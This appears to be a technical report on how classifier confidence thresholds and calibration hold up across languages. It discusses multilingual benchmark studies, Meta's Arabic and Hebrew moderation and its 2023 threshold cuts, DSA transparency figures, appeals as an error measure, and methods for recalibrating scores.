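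On gpt-6-luna, the other languages lost coverage. Some had error rates above 5% at a threshold of 0.9 and needed a stricter one, and in a few, almost no threshold was strict enough. Coverage in Javanese fell to about 10%.

When a model gives wrong answers with high confidence, only a strict threshold keeps errors down, and that threshold also rejects many correct answers. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026) reports the same weakness in Jev, a commercial decision model, on regional languages of Indonesia. Jev's calibration error was lower on these languages than on Indonesian in two of three datasets and about the same in the third, but its confidence was worse at separating right from wrong answers in all three.

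The fitted thresholds were also unreliable, meeting the 5% target on average but exceeding it in about half of the trials. Certifying that a threshold will stay within the target takes more labelled examples.

### A promise of 95% accuracy

Operators often want a guarantee, for example that at least 95% of the answers a system handles alone will be right. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) tested whether such a guarantee, set in English, holds in other languages. Brom used the same collection of voice-assistant requests as Yao and colleagues, but gave Jev only five options for each request, the correct one and four others chosen at random. Brom picked the threshold on English requests and checked it on different requests in 51 other languages and regional variants. Brom repeated this with 2,000 random samples of the English requests and counted the guarantee as met only if the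 resulting thresholds nearly always kept at least 95% of the answers handled alone correct.

Jev kept the promise in 8 of the 51. Its calibration error was low everywhere, between 0.9% and 3.0%.

With only five options to choose from, Jev was right so often in English that a threshold set for 95% accuracy accepted over 99% of its answers. Those answers were 96.2% correct, 1.2 points above the target. When the threshold was reused, Jev still met the target wherever accuracy fell by 1.1 points or less, but missed it wherever accuracy fell by 1.2 points or more. The largest drop was 9.4 points.

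Good calibration doesn't prevent this, because the accuracy of the accepted answers is an average that depends on the mix of confidence scores. Suppose a calibrated model with a threshold of 0.5 gives 950 English answers a confidence of 0.98 and 50 a confidence of 0.60. It accepts all of them, and 96.1% are right. If the split in another language is 850 and 150, it still accepts them all, but only 92.3% are right. The scores are equally well calibrated in both languages, but the second has more low-confidence answers, and the threshold is too low to exclude them.

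Any other change that lowers accuracy by a point or two has the same effect. When Brom added typing errors, swapped some words and removed punctuation in the English requests, Jev's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 94.8%. Thresholds chosen on clean English text then missed the 95% target in 75% of the trials. A system that barely meets a 95% target in English can therefore miss it after small changes to the text, even if the language stays the same.

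### When errors rise and when deferrals rise

Du and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both found more deferred answers and more errors, although their results seem to conflict. Du's models showed both problems in Tamil. In Yao's study, the error rate among accepted answers on Perplexity Decider rose from 3.6% in English to 8.2% in Albanian, the worst case, even though coverage fell. Which problem is greater depends heavily on the task.

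| Test | Other language | Answers accepted, English and other | Errors among them, English and other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, many tasks, 25 models | Tamil | 86%, 80% | 5%, 10% |
| Yao and colleagues, 59 options, Perplexity Decider | Swahili | 78%, 48% | 3.6%, 4.0% |
| Yao and colleagues, 59 options, gpt-6-luna | Swahili | 59%, 36% | 5.1%, 5.8% |
| Yao and colleagues, inference, gpt-6-luna | Swahili | 68%, 56% | 11%, 28% |

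At a threshold of 0.9, the same interface mostly deferred more Swahili requests when it had to choose among 59 options, but made far more errors when it had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its error rate on this inference task reached 29% in Urdu. A threshold fitted to 5% errors on English inference questions also did not keep errors to 5% on new questions in any of the 15 languages tested, including English. The inference results come from only 300 questions per language, but the differences are too large to be noise.

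Du and colleagues also found that inference was the worst task, with accuracy falling by 9.8 points but confidence by only 4.0. Neither changed much when the task was to identify a text's topic. A model can often recognize the topic of a foreign text from a few familiar words, but misunderstanding a negation can reverse its answer to an inference question without making it less confident.

The number of options matters too. With 59 options, many of them similar, a slightly unclear request spreads the probability over several, and the top one drops below 0.9. Brom's five random options rarely include a close competitor, so the top one stays above the threshold whether or not it is right. The comparison isn't exact, because Jev is a different model from the three that Yao and colleagues tested, but it was given the same requests and had the opposite result.

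The studies also set their thresholds differently. Yao and colleagues fixed theirs at 0.9, while the other two studies lowered theirs as far as English accuracy allowed. When Yao and colleagues did the same in a smaller test, the English threshold fell to 0.74, and the error rate exceeded 5% in 12 of 51 languages. Each language had only 67 test requests, so some of those 12 results may be due to chance.

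Some models give high confidence scores in every language, regardless of accuracy. One small open model accepted 71% to 83% of the inference questions in each language, with error rates of up to 34%. Someone who compared only coverage across languages would have missed these errors.

Brom's results suggest that an operator who knows how much accuracy falls in a language can predict the extra errors fairly well. *Shared Doubt* (2026) supports this with a different method. It trained small classifiers to estimate how likely a language model's answer was to be right, then applied them to languages they weren't trained on. Their calibration carried over best where the model was about equally accurate in both languages. The Urdu results on gpt-6-luna show that accuracy doesn't predict deferrals nearly as well, so coverage needs to be measured separately.

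### What the safety questions add

Du and colleagues included four parallel tests of safety. Three ask whether a request is harmful, and RTP-LX asks about toxicity.

| Safety test | Other languages | Accuracy in English | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 13 | 56.6% | −6.1 | −1.3 |
| PolyGuardPrompts | 13 | 90.8% | −4.7 | −1.5 |
| MultiJail | 5 | 84.0% | −3.5 | −1.5 |
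| SEA-SafeguardBench | 5 | 89.6% | −1.1 | −1.0 |

Across all the safety questions, accuracy fell by 4.3 points but confidence fell by only 1.3, so confidence tracked accuracy even less well than it did overall. In Swahili, accuracy on the safety questions fell by 15 points and over-confidence grew by 11.6 points, the largest increase in over-confidence for any group of tasks in any language.

Most of the Swahili loss came from RTP-LX, where accuracy dropped by 37 points, compared with 20 in Thai. These figures should be treated with caution because each language had at most 100 items and the models were right on only 56.6% of the English ones. That low English score suggests that the models' standard for toxicity differs from that of the people who labelled the test. The results also don't separate misses from false positives.

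Safety accuracy fell by only 5 points in Tamil, where the models otherwise did worst. The true loss could be much larger, because GPT-6 Astra translated the Tamil toxicity items, while people translated the Swahili ones.

If harmful Swahili requests get lower scores, as correct Swahili answers did, a guard model that blocks only above 0.9 could let them through. Over-confidence could cause it either to miss harmful requests or to block harmless ones.

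*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tests a multilingual toxicity classifier, with its blocking threshold fixed at 0.5, on implicit hate and on harmless texts that resemble it, such as replies that argue against hate. Across 11 languages, the classifier flagged between 39% and 62% of the harmless texts and missed between 19% and 54% of the hateful ones. Its calibration in each language determined which error was more common.

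These texts are deliberately difficult, so the rates on ordinary posts would be lower. Still, the results are a reason not to expect too much from separate thresholds. In nine of the 11 languages, the classifier ranked the texts worse than a small version of Qwen3Guard, whose AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.73. With rankings that close to chance, moving one language's threshold to reduce wrongly flagged replies would mostly cause the classifier to miss more hate.

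## What have audits of moderation on large platforms found?

The best-documented case is Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. A review of its moderation in 2021 found more wrongful removals per user in Arabic than in Hebrew, and more missed violations in Hebrew. In October 2023, Meta lowered its thresholds for certain territories. The published accounts of this change don't mention whether Meta measured calibration. European Union law now requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation in each official EU language, but the platforms calculate these figures so differently that comparing them is of little use.

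Unlike laboratory tests, audits of working platforms show what happened to real posts. But auditors rarely get a labelled random sample of those posts, so they can seldom calculate recall or a false positive rate.

### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas. Civil society groups complained to Meta that it was restricting Palestinian speech and that antisemitic content was increasing. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on individual posts, recommended an independent examination of moderation in Arabic and Hebrew. Meta commissioned BSR, a consultancy on responsible business, to conduct it. BSR worked from September 2021 to April 2022 and published its findings in September 2022.

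BSR interviewed Meta staff and people affected by the company's decisions. It also reviewed individual removals and internal data on human and automated enforcement, including Arabic and Hebrew cases from Israel and Palestine. Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user, and its systems proactively detected possible violations at a significantly higher rate in Arabic. It missed more violations in Hebrew. But both kinds of error occurred on both sides, as Meta also left up praise of Hamas and incitement against Israelis, and wrongly removed posts from Israeli accounts.

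BSR published no error rates because it judged Meta's data not good enough for detailed disclosure, and it states that its findings are not an audit. Nobody had measured how much content in each language broke the rules. The number of wrongful removals per user also depends on how much people post, so it is not a false positive rate. If Arabic speakers had posted three times as much about the conflict per person, they would have had about three times as many wrongful removals per person, even if the classifier wrongly flagged the same share of harmless posts in every language.

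Some of the causes BSR identified concern classifiers. Meta had a hostile speech classifier for Arabic but none for Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff in the weeks before the crisis. The Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects. That dialect is less common, and the human reviewers who labeled the training data may have misunderstood it, so the classifiers may have learned their mistakes.

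Other causes had nothing to do with classifier scores, so even perfectly calibrated thresholds would not have fixed them. Meta's policy on dangerous organisations draws on US terrorism lists, which include Hamas. Because Hamas governs Gaza, Palestinians were more likely to break the policy when discussing their own politics. A contractor's employee found the name of the Al Aqsa Brigade on a US Treasury list and added #AlAqsa to a blocklist, which hid search results for a hashtag that also names one of Islam's holiest mosques. The number of cases awaiting review also rose as much as tenfold on peak days.

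In Sissons, *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact*, Meta's director of human rights replied that Meta had launched a Hebrew hostile speech classifier since May 2021 and was considering whether it could send Arabic posts to reviewers who knew the right dialect.

### A lower threshold for the Palestinian territories

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, hateful comments from the region surged on Instagram. Two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023) reported that managers had tightened the automatic filters, then tightened them further only for the Palestinian territories. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* gives the figures from that story. Meta normally required 80% certainty from its classifier that a comment was hostile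 before hiding it, but lowered this threshold to 40% in the region and then to 25% for Palestinian areas.

If the scores were calibrated, each threshold would imply a judgement about how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. Another possible justification for a new threshold is that the odds of a comment being hostile have increased. The last column of this table shows how large that increase would have to be to make the new threshold equivalent to the old 80%.

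| Comments from | Threshold | Costs that would justify it | Increase in odds that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere | 80% | Wrongly hiding is 4 times as bad as missing | None |
| Israel, Lebanon and neighbours | 40% | Missing is 1.5 times as bad as wrongly hiding | 6-fold |
| Palestinian territories | 25% | Missing is 3 times as bad as wrongly hiding | 12-fold |

Either reason could be legitimate. In a war, a missed call to violence may well do more harm than usual. And if hostile comments become much more common, then by Bayes' rule, scores that were accurate in September are too low in October. Ynetnews reports a five- to tenfold increase in comments in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, along with more violent content. If hostile comments increased that much while ordinary ones stayed level, a threshold of 40% would be roughly as strict as 80% had been before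 the war.

Meta's explanation was closer to the second. A spokesperson told the Journal that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so the company had to lower the threshold there to match results elsewhere. The first reduction had worked well in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent content kept coming from Palestinian areas. This account suggests Meta adjusted the threshold until it had hidden enough comments, rather than working out how often comments with a given score were hostile.

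That method can't distinguish frequent hostility from a weak classifier. Schechner and colleagues also reported that Meta's tools worked poorly on the Palestinian dialect. If the classifier gave hostile comments in that dialect lower scores but scored harmless ones as before, many hostile comments would stay visible at 40%, just as they would if hostility were more common. Lowering the threshold would then hide far more harmless comments, as it did for the made-up classifier whose scores for harmful content fell. Meta could have distinguished the two explanations by having people who know the dialect label a random sample of comments at each score.

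The thresholds depended on where a comment came from, not on its language. An Arabic comment that scored 30% would be hidden if it came from Ramallah but not if it came from Haifa or Beirut. Employees objected in an internal forum for Muslim staff. Meta had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world, and one employee wrote, "What we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed at the moment."

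Meta acknowledged internally in October 2023 that it hadn't been using its new Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked enough data for the system to work adequately, according to the Journal's report, as quoted in The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023). Lowering the classifier's threshold would therefore have had no effect on those comments. By September 2023, Meta had closed BSR's recommendation to keep working on Hebrew classifiers, which is not among the ten recommendations still in progress that month.

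### Lawful posts taken down

Users can still click to see a hidden comment, but Meta also lowered the thresholds for removing posts. Two Oversight Board decisions published in December 2023 describe these changes. *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* covers the classifiers for hate speech, incitement and bullying, and *Al-Shifa Hospital* covers the one for graphic content. Meta told the Board that the lower thresholds were temporary and applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. On December 11, more than two months after the attack, Meta had not restored the old thresholds. Neither decision gives the thresholds for removal.

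In the second case, an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, with a caption in Arabic and English. Meta's software removed it for showing graphic violence. The user appealed, and the software rejected the appeal, without human review, because its classifiers had "a high confidence level" that the post broke the rules. After the Board chose the case, Meta said it couldn't tell whether the video showed internal organs, which its rules prohibited, but that the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen either way because the user had shared it to raise awareness.

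The Board thought that the lowered threshold might have made such mistakes more likely. For this video, an inaccurate score may have mattered more than the threshold. If the classifier was highly confident, the post would probably have exceeded the old threshold too, so restoring that threshold would not have prevented the mistake.

The video in the hostage case showed a woman begging her kidnappers for her life. Meta's software had matched it to a bank of videos that the company had already decided to remove, so its removal didn't depend on any threshold. Meta applied no strike to the user's account because it expected automatic matching to catch people who were condemning the attacks.

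Instagram also hid harmless comments. The Intercept examined several that contained the Palestinian flag emoji and didn't mention Hamas or any other banned group. One consisted only of three flags. Meta said that it hid the flag only in certain offensive contexts and had no special policy for it. The lower threshold may have been responsible, but the screenshots don't include scores. The three-flag comment isn't in any language, so a threshold fitted to Arabic wouldn't necessarily have prevented that mistake.

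### A missing classifier, a poor classifier and a moved threshold

Meta had three separate problems in these two languages, and each calls for a different remedy.

Without a working Hebrew classifier, Meta had to rely more on user reports, human reviewers and other tools. It missed more violations as a result, and changing a threshold could not reduce these misses. According to MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), Facebook's internal documents showed that the company also lacked staff and automated filters that understood Hindi and Bengali, so moderators never flagged anti-Muslim hate speech from a Hindu nationalist group in India. New America's *Meta's Missteps* describes a 2021 internal slide that gives the lack of non-English classifiers as one reason most of Facebook's safety systems worked much less well outside the United States.

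Meta had a classifier that covered Palestinian Arabic, but it was probably poor. If it confuses harmful and harmless posts in the dialect, it needs better training data rather than a new threshold. BSR recommended that Meta consider a classifier for the dialect and send Arabic posts to reviewers from the right region. This routing would also help the classifier, because the reviewers' decisions become its training labels.

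In an update on BSR's recommendations, Meta (2024) reported that it was still working on routing Arabic content by dialect. It had concluded from an internal assessment that specialised routing for several dialects would make moderation of the most serious Arabic content more precise. Meta also said that after October 7 it was able to route Arabic content "more appropriately" across its systems and had added moderators for Hebrew. The update gives no error rates from before or after these changes.

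By cutting the thresholds to 40% and 25%, Meta deliberately accepted more wrongful hiding in return for fewer misses. It could reverse the cuts in minutes, whereas building a classifier takes months. But Meta didn't measure errors evenly across languages, which it needed to do to know how the cuts affected each one. Documents from spring 2024 describe a programme in which experts check a sample of decisions to calculate an accuracy score, which Meta calls "policy precision". The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) reports that the programme covered Arabic, English, Spanish and Thai, but that the documents called such scoring "unfeasible" for some Hebrew decisions. A former employee blamed a shortage of reviewers who could read Hebrew. Meta replied that it had several other ways to measure accuracy in Hebrew, including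 Hebrew-speaking auditors.

### What platforms report under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to publish accuracy indicators for their automated moderation. Under Article 42(2)(c), they must break these down by each official language of the member states. In 2024, the European Commission added a common template in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835*, which includes accuracy, precision and recall. The first reports to use the template cover the second half of 2025.

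The template also counts mixed-language content under the language of the violation. A German video with English subtitles counts as German if the violation is in the speech, and as English if it is in the subtitles. If the violation is only in the images, platforms leave the item out of the figures by language. Platforms can choose to add a false positive rate. They must describe the settings of their automated tools in words, but the template has no field for a threshold.

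*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first transparency reports from eight platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages. LinkedIn covered 22, although the paper elsewhere lists it among the platforms that reported by country, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest reported by neither language nor country. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content. Country figures are a poor substitute for language figures, because those for Belgium mix Dutch, French and German, and those for Germany include posts in Turkish and Arabic.

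The paper gives each platform's overall figures, which reveal a more basic problem. If accuracy $A$, precision $P$ and recall $R$ all describe the same set of posts, they determine what share $\pi$ of those posts broke the rules. Misses make up $\pi(1-R)$ of the set and false alarms make up $\pi R(1/P-1)$, and together they must equal $1-A$, so

$$\pi = \frac{1-A}{1 + R/P - 2R}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula.

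| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible (145%) |

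Facebook seems to have measured its systems on a set resembling all posts, few of which break the rules. TikTok's figures make sense only if nearly every post in its set was a violation, which would be likely if it mainly checked posts its systems had already flagged. Recall on such a set doesn't count harmful posts that the systems missed, so TikTok's 93.8% recall and Facebook's 52% aren't evidence that TikTok catches more harmful posts. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of posts, though they could be averages over several classifiers. The Commission's instructions may be part of the problem, because they call for the recall of "automatically removed content", which by definition excludes posts that a system missed.

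YouTube's systems caught only 0.15% of violating user content. Their accuracy was still 98.9%, the same as software that flagged nothing would have had.

A change in method can also look like a change in performance. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, and the figure in the new template for the second half was 91.8%. A difference in how TikTok calculated the two figures is a more likely explanation than a sudden tenfold rise in its error rate.

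Reports in a consistent format would still help. Suppose a platform used the same method for every language and found a recall of 70% in German and 30% in Maltese, with equal precision. It would know that it was missing a larger share of violating content in Maltese, though it would need the classifier's scores to tell whether a lower threshold could fix that. A single overall accuracy figure hides such differences. X, for example, acts on some flagged content without human review on the basis of a model's historical accuracy. If most of that history is in English, the figure may greatly overstate the model's accuracy in Maltese.

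Outsiders can't fill the gaps using the EU's public database, where platforms record each decision to restrict content. The eight platforms submitted 630 million records for the second half of 2025, but the law doesn't oblige platforms to report the language of the content they moderated, as *Trading nuance for scale?* points out. The records also don't reliably identify automated decisions. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram marked none of their decisions as fully automated, even though both described extensive automation in their reports.

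The reports by language also wouldn't have revealed the problems in the Meta case, because neither Arabic nor Hebrew is an official EU language. Meta's worldwide figures average over hundreds of billions of posts without separating languages, so they could hide a much higher error rate in one dialect. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed less than 1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in that quarter, and less than 0.1% by mistake. If both figures were close to these limits, about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) then reported that the number of false positives had more than doubled.

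### Why overturned appeals are a weak measure of error

When error rates aren't available, people often look at appeals instead. The Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms under the Digital Services Act. In its first report, which covers November 2024 to August 2025, it ruled against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube in more than three quarters of its decisions. But Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that some of those rulings went to the user by default because the platform never sent the content. People who take a dispute to an outside body also usually have a better case than most.

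The share of appeals that succeed can even be higher in the language with fewer mistaken removals. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages and decides every appeal correctly.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 100 | 300 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 50 | 30 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 45 | 70 |
| Share of appeals overturned | 53% | 30% |

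The platform made three times as many mistakes in language B, but its overturn rate there was much lower because only a tenth of the people it wronged appealed. They may not have known they could appeal, or the form may not have been in their language.

Some people who try to appeal can't. For a report on the censorship of Palestinian content, Human Rights Watch (2023) collected 1,050 cases from more than 60 countries, and the appeal mechanism malfunctioned in over 300 of them. The cases may not be representative, so they don't give a failure rate for Meta as a whole, but they do show that many wrongful removals could be missing from the appeal statistics. BSR found that users who don't appeal also keep the strikes on their accounts. Those strikes can make their later posts harder to find.

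Appeals can also fail when the user is right. In the Al-Shifa case, the appeal was rejected automatically, and the removal would have counted as correct if the Oversight Board had not chosen to hear the case. In July 2024, Meta's software mistakenly removed a video posted by Human Rights Watch with an Arabic caption that accused Hamas-led groups of war crimes against civilians. The organization appealed without success (Human Rights Watch, 2024). If a classifier misreads Arabic and the platform also uses it to judge appeals, those appeals are least likely to correct the classifier's worst errors.

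Missed violations are even less visible, because someone whose hateful post stays up has no reason to complain. People who reported the post can appeal a platform's decision to leave it up, but someone who understands the language has to report it first. Appeals therefore provide little evidence of the under-enforcement that BSR found in Hebrew, and a platform that adjusted its thresholds based on appeals would mostly end up removing less.

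## How can a classifier's scores be recalibrated for one language?

Recalibration passes every score in a language through a fixed function, so that a corrected score of 0.8 means the same as a score of 0.8 in English. For a single blocking decision, this has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for the language. If the function turns 0.55 into 0.80, a threshold of 0.80 on the corrected scores flags the same texts as a threshold of 0.55 on the original ones. Recalibration is more useful than a separate threshold when a platform applies several thresholds, derives them from how harmful each type of error is, or sorts texts in many languages into one review queue.

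All but one of the usual recalibration methods work on the logit $z$. If a company's service returns only a two-class score $p$, a team can still compute the logit as $z = \ln(p/(1-p))$.

| Method | Corrected logit | What it needs from the language | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $z/T$ | Labelled texts | Scores stretched away from 0.5 or bunched around it |
| Platt scaling | $az+b$ | Labelled texts | A shift, a stretch or both |
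| Isotonic regression | None; fits a rising curve to the scores | Many labelled texts | Any distortion that keeps texts in order |
| Prevalence correction | $z$ plus the change in the log-odds of harm | The prevalence of harm | Rarer or more common harm |
| Contextual calibration | $z$ minus the logit of an empty text | No texts | A constant lean towards one label |
| Batch calibration | $z$ minus the logit of the average score | Unlabelled texts | A shift, if about half the texts are harmful |

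None of these methods removes an overlap between the scores of harmful and harmless texts. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) explains that Platt scaling with a positive $a$ keeps scores in the same order, so AUROC can't change. This holds within a language, but the order of texts in different languages can change because each language has its own recalibration function. If Thai logits need an offset of 1, a Thai text that scored 0.60 rises to 0.80 and moves ahead of an English text at 0.70 in the queue.

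### Why temperature cannot undo a shift

*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) gives the two-class formulas for temperature scaling and Platt scaling:

$$p_{\text{temperature}} = \sigma(z/T), \qquad p_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma(az + b)$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes scores towards 0 and 1. Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with no offset (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). A team fits either method by minimising the average log loss on labelled texts. The log loss is $-\ln p$ for a harmful text and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a harmless one, so it is large when a confident score is wrong.

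Suppose every logit in another language is 1 lower than in English. These are the scores of four texts before and after correction:

| English score | Score in the other language | With $T = 2$ | With $T = 0.5$ | With an offset of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

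With a threshold of 0.5, the system should block the first three texts, but in the other language it blocks only the first. No temperature can change that, because a score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, which stays 0 when divided by any temperature, and a negative logit stays negative. Each of the two temperatures in the table corrects the scores at one end of the scale but makes those at the other end worse. A downward shift makes the classifier too confident that texts are harmless and not confident enough that they are harmful, while a temperature can only raise or lower its confidence in both answers together.

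At thresholds other than 0.5, a temperature changes decisions and can match the effect of an offset at one of them. At a threshold of 0.8, a temperature of 0.28 flags the same texts as the offset of 1. At a threshold of 0.2, the same temperature flags only texts with logits above −0.39, but the right cut-off is −2.39. If every logit in the other language is half what it should be, a temperature is the right correction, because $T = 0.5$ restores all the scores.

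Scores can also shift when the style of the text changes but the language doesn't. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, trained a Polish classifier mostly on declarative text and tested it on 520 prompts that tell a chatbot to do something, nearly all of them harmful. The classifier still ranked the prompts well, but it gave the harmful ones much lower probabilities. They report that a separate temperature for each category of harm recovered the lost performance, while Platt scaling and isotonic regression did not. This is surprising, since Platt scaling can make any adjustment that a temperature can. However, they also fitted a new threshold for each category. These thresholds must account for the recovery, because a temperature alone would not have changed any verdict at a threshold of 0.5.

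### Fitting a curve instead of a line

Platt scaling assumes that the same stretch and offset suit all scores. If only the highest scores are bunched together in a language, isotonic regression may fit better because it can fit a rising curve of any shape.

Suppose a team labels 100 texts at each of four scores and finds that 5% are harmful at a score of 0.2, 30% at 0.4, 20% at 0.6 and 70% at 0.8. The share falls from 30% to 20% where it should rise, so the method merges those two groups and gives both their average. The corrected scores are 0.05, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.70.

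The texts that scored 0.4 and 0.6 now have the same score, so no threshold can separate them. If the drop was an accident of a small sample, the team has lost a real difference. Perspective's scores went through isotonic regression, so flat steps like this one might explain why so many German tweets shared the same values, but this is untested.

The main drawback of isotonic regression in a low-resource language is that it needs a lot of labelled data. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration in multilingual language models, fitted its isotonic curves on 12,000 examples from one benchmark and 15,000 from another. Few teams have that many labelled texts in Sinhala or Yoruba. Platt scaling is a safer choice for such languages because it fits only two parameters.

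### Correcting for the share of harmful texts

If harm is rarer or more common in a language but texts within each class look the same, no labelled scores are necessary. By Bayes' rule, the corrected logit is

$$z' = z + \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{1-\pi_{\text{new}}} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{1-\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the prevalence in the data on which the scores were calibrated and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the prevalence in the new language. With Tonneau and colleagues' rates of hateful tweets, 0.19% in English and 0.60% in French, the correction for French adds 1.15 to every logit of a classifier calibrated on English, which turns a score of 0.50 into 0.76.

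The prevalence estimate doesn't have to be very precise. The Portuguese sample contained only 32 hateful tweets, so the true rate could plausibly be a third lower or 40% higher. Even then, the offset would be wrong by less than 0.4.

A more common mistake is to ignore the difference in prevalence between the labelled sample and ordinary comments. Teams often label texts that the classifier or users have already flagged, because a random sample contains so little harm. Suppose half the texts in such a sample are harmful, compared with 2.5% of ordinary comments. Platt scaling fitted on the sample builds the 50% into its offset. A corrected score of 0.80 would be right for the sample, but an ordinary comment with that score would have a probability of only about 0.09 of being harmful. The prevalence formula can remove this error if the flagged texts resemble other texts of the same class, which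 is doubtful when the classifier flagged them.

The formula doesn't work if one class is missing. In the test set that Górski and colleagues used, 97% of the prompts counted as crime and almost none were safe. Thresholds fitted on those prompts flagged every safe text as crime, because there were almost no safe examples to show where such texts score. Refitting on a more balanced set made the classifier usable, but it then missed more of the hostile prompts. A calibration set for a new language therefore needs ordinary harmless texts as well as examples of abuse.

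### Corrections without labels

Contextual calibration starts by giving a guard model a text with no content, such as a single space. If the guard leans towards one answer even then, the method treats the lean as a bias and subtracts it. For two classes, the corrected logit is

$$z' = z - z_{\text{empty}}$$

Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 gave a prompt containing only a space a 90.5% probability of being safe, so the method adds 2.25 to all its logits. WildGuard gave the same prompt 99.5%, so the method adds 5.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the corrected WildGuard would flag any prompt that originally scored above 0.005. Leaning toward "safe" here may not be a bias, because an empty prompt is harmless.

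Calibrating with a space doesn't correct the difference between languages. A space isn't in any language, so with the same instructions it produces the same offset for Thai as for English. A team would need an empty phrase in each language, such as a translation of "not available", but Liu and colleagues tested only the space.

Batch calibration replaces the empty text with a batch of real, unlabelled ones. If $\bar p$ is the batch's average harm score,

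$$z' = z - \ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}$$

This correction moves a text with the average score to 0.5, which makes sense only if roughly half the batch is harmful. Suppose a calibrated classifier reads comments of which 5% are harmful. Its average score is 0.05, so after the correction it blocks every comment with at least a 5% chance of being harmful. Subtracting the average for English texts as well would avoid this problem, but only if harm is equally common in both languages. Centring each language's embeddings has the same weakness.

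Liu and colleagues compared these two methods with temperature scaling on nine guard models available in 2024. Before any correction, the lowest average ECE was 14.4% on users' prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% on chatbots' responses, from MD-Judge. The table gives the average ECE over seven sets of prompts. Liu and colleagues set the temperature using one of those sets, XSTest, which has 450 prompts.

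| Guard model | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 29.5% |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 28.7% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |

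Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works best for prompts, but their choice of test sets makes it look better than it is. Two of the seven sets contain only harmful prompts, and on those, any large upward offset looks like an improvement. WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on one of them but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on an OpenAI set of mostly harmless prompts. Without the two harmful-only sets, contextual calibration raises ECE from 20.7% to 22.0% for Llama Guard 2 and from 19.2% to 19.9% for Llama Guard 3, though it still helps the first Llama Guard and the defensive version of Aegis Guard.

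Batch calibration fails on the same two sets for the opposite reason. It subtracts the average score as if it were a bias, but that average is high because every prompt is harmful. On the set where contextual calibration did so well, batch calibration raised WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 30.6%. Liu and colleagues also suspect that unequal shares of harmful texts explain the method's poor results.

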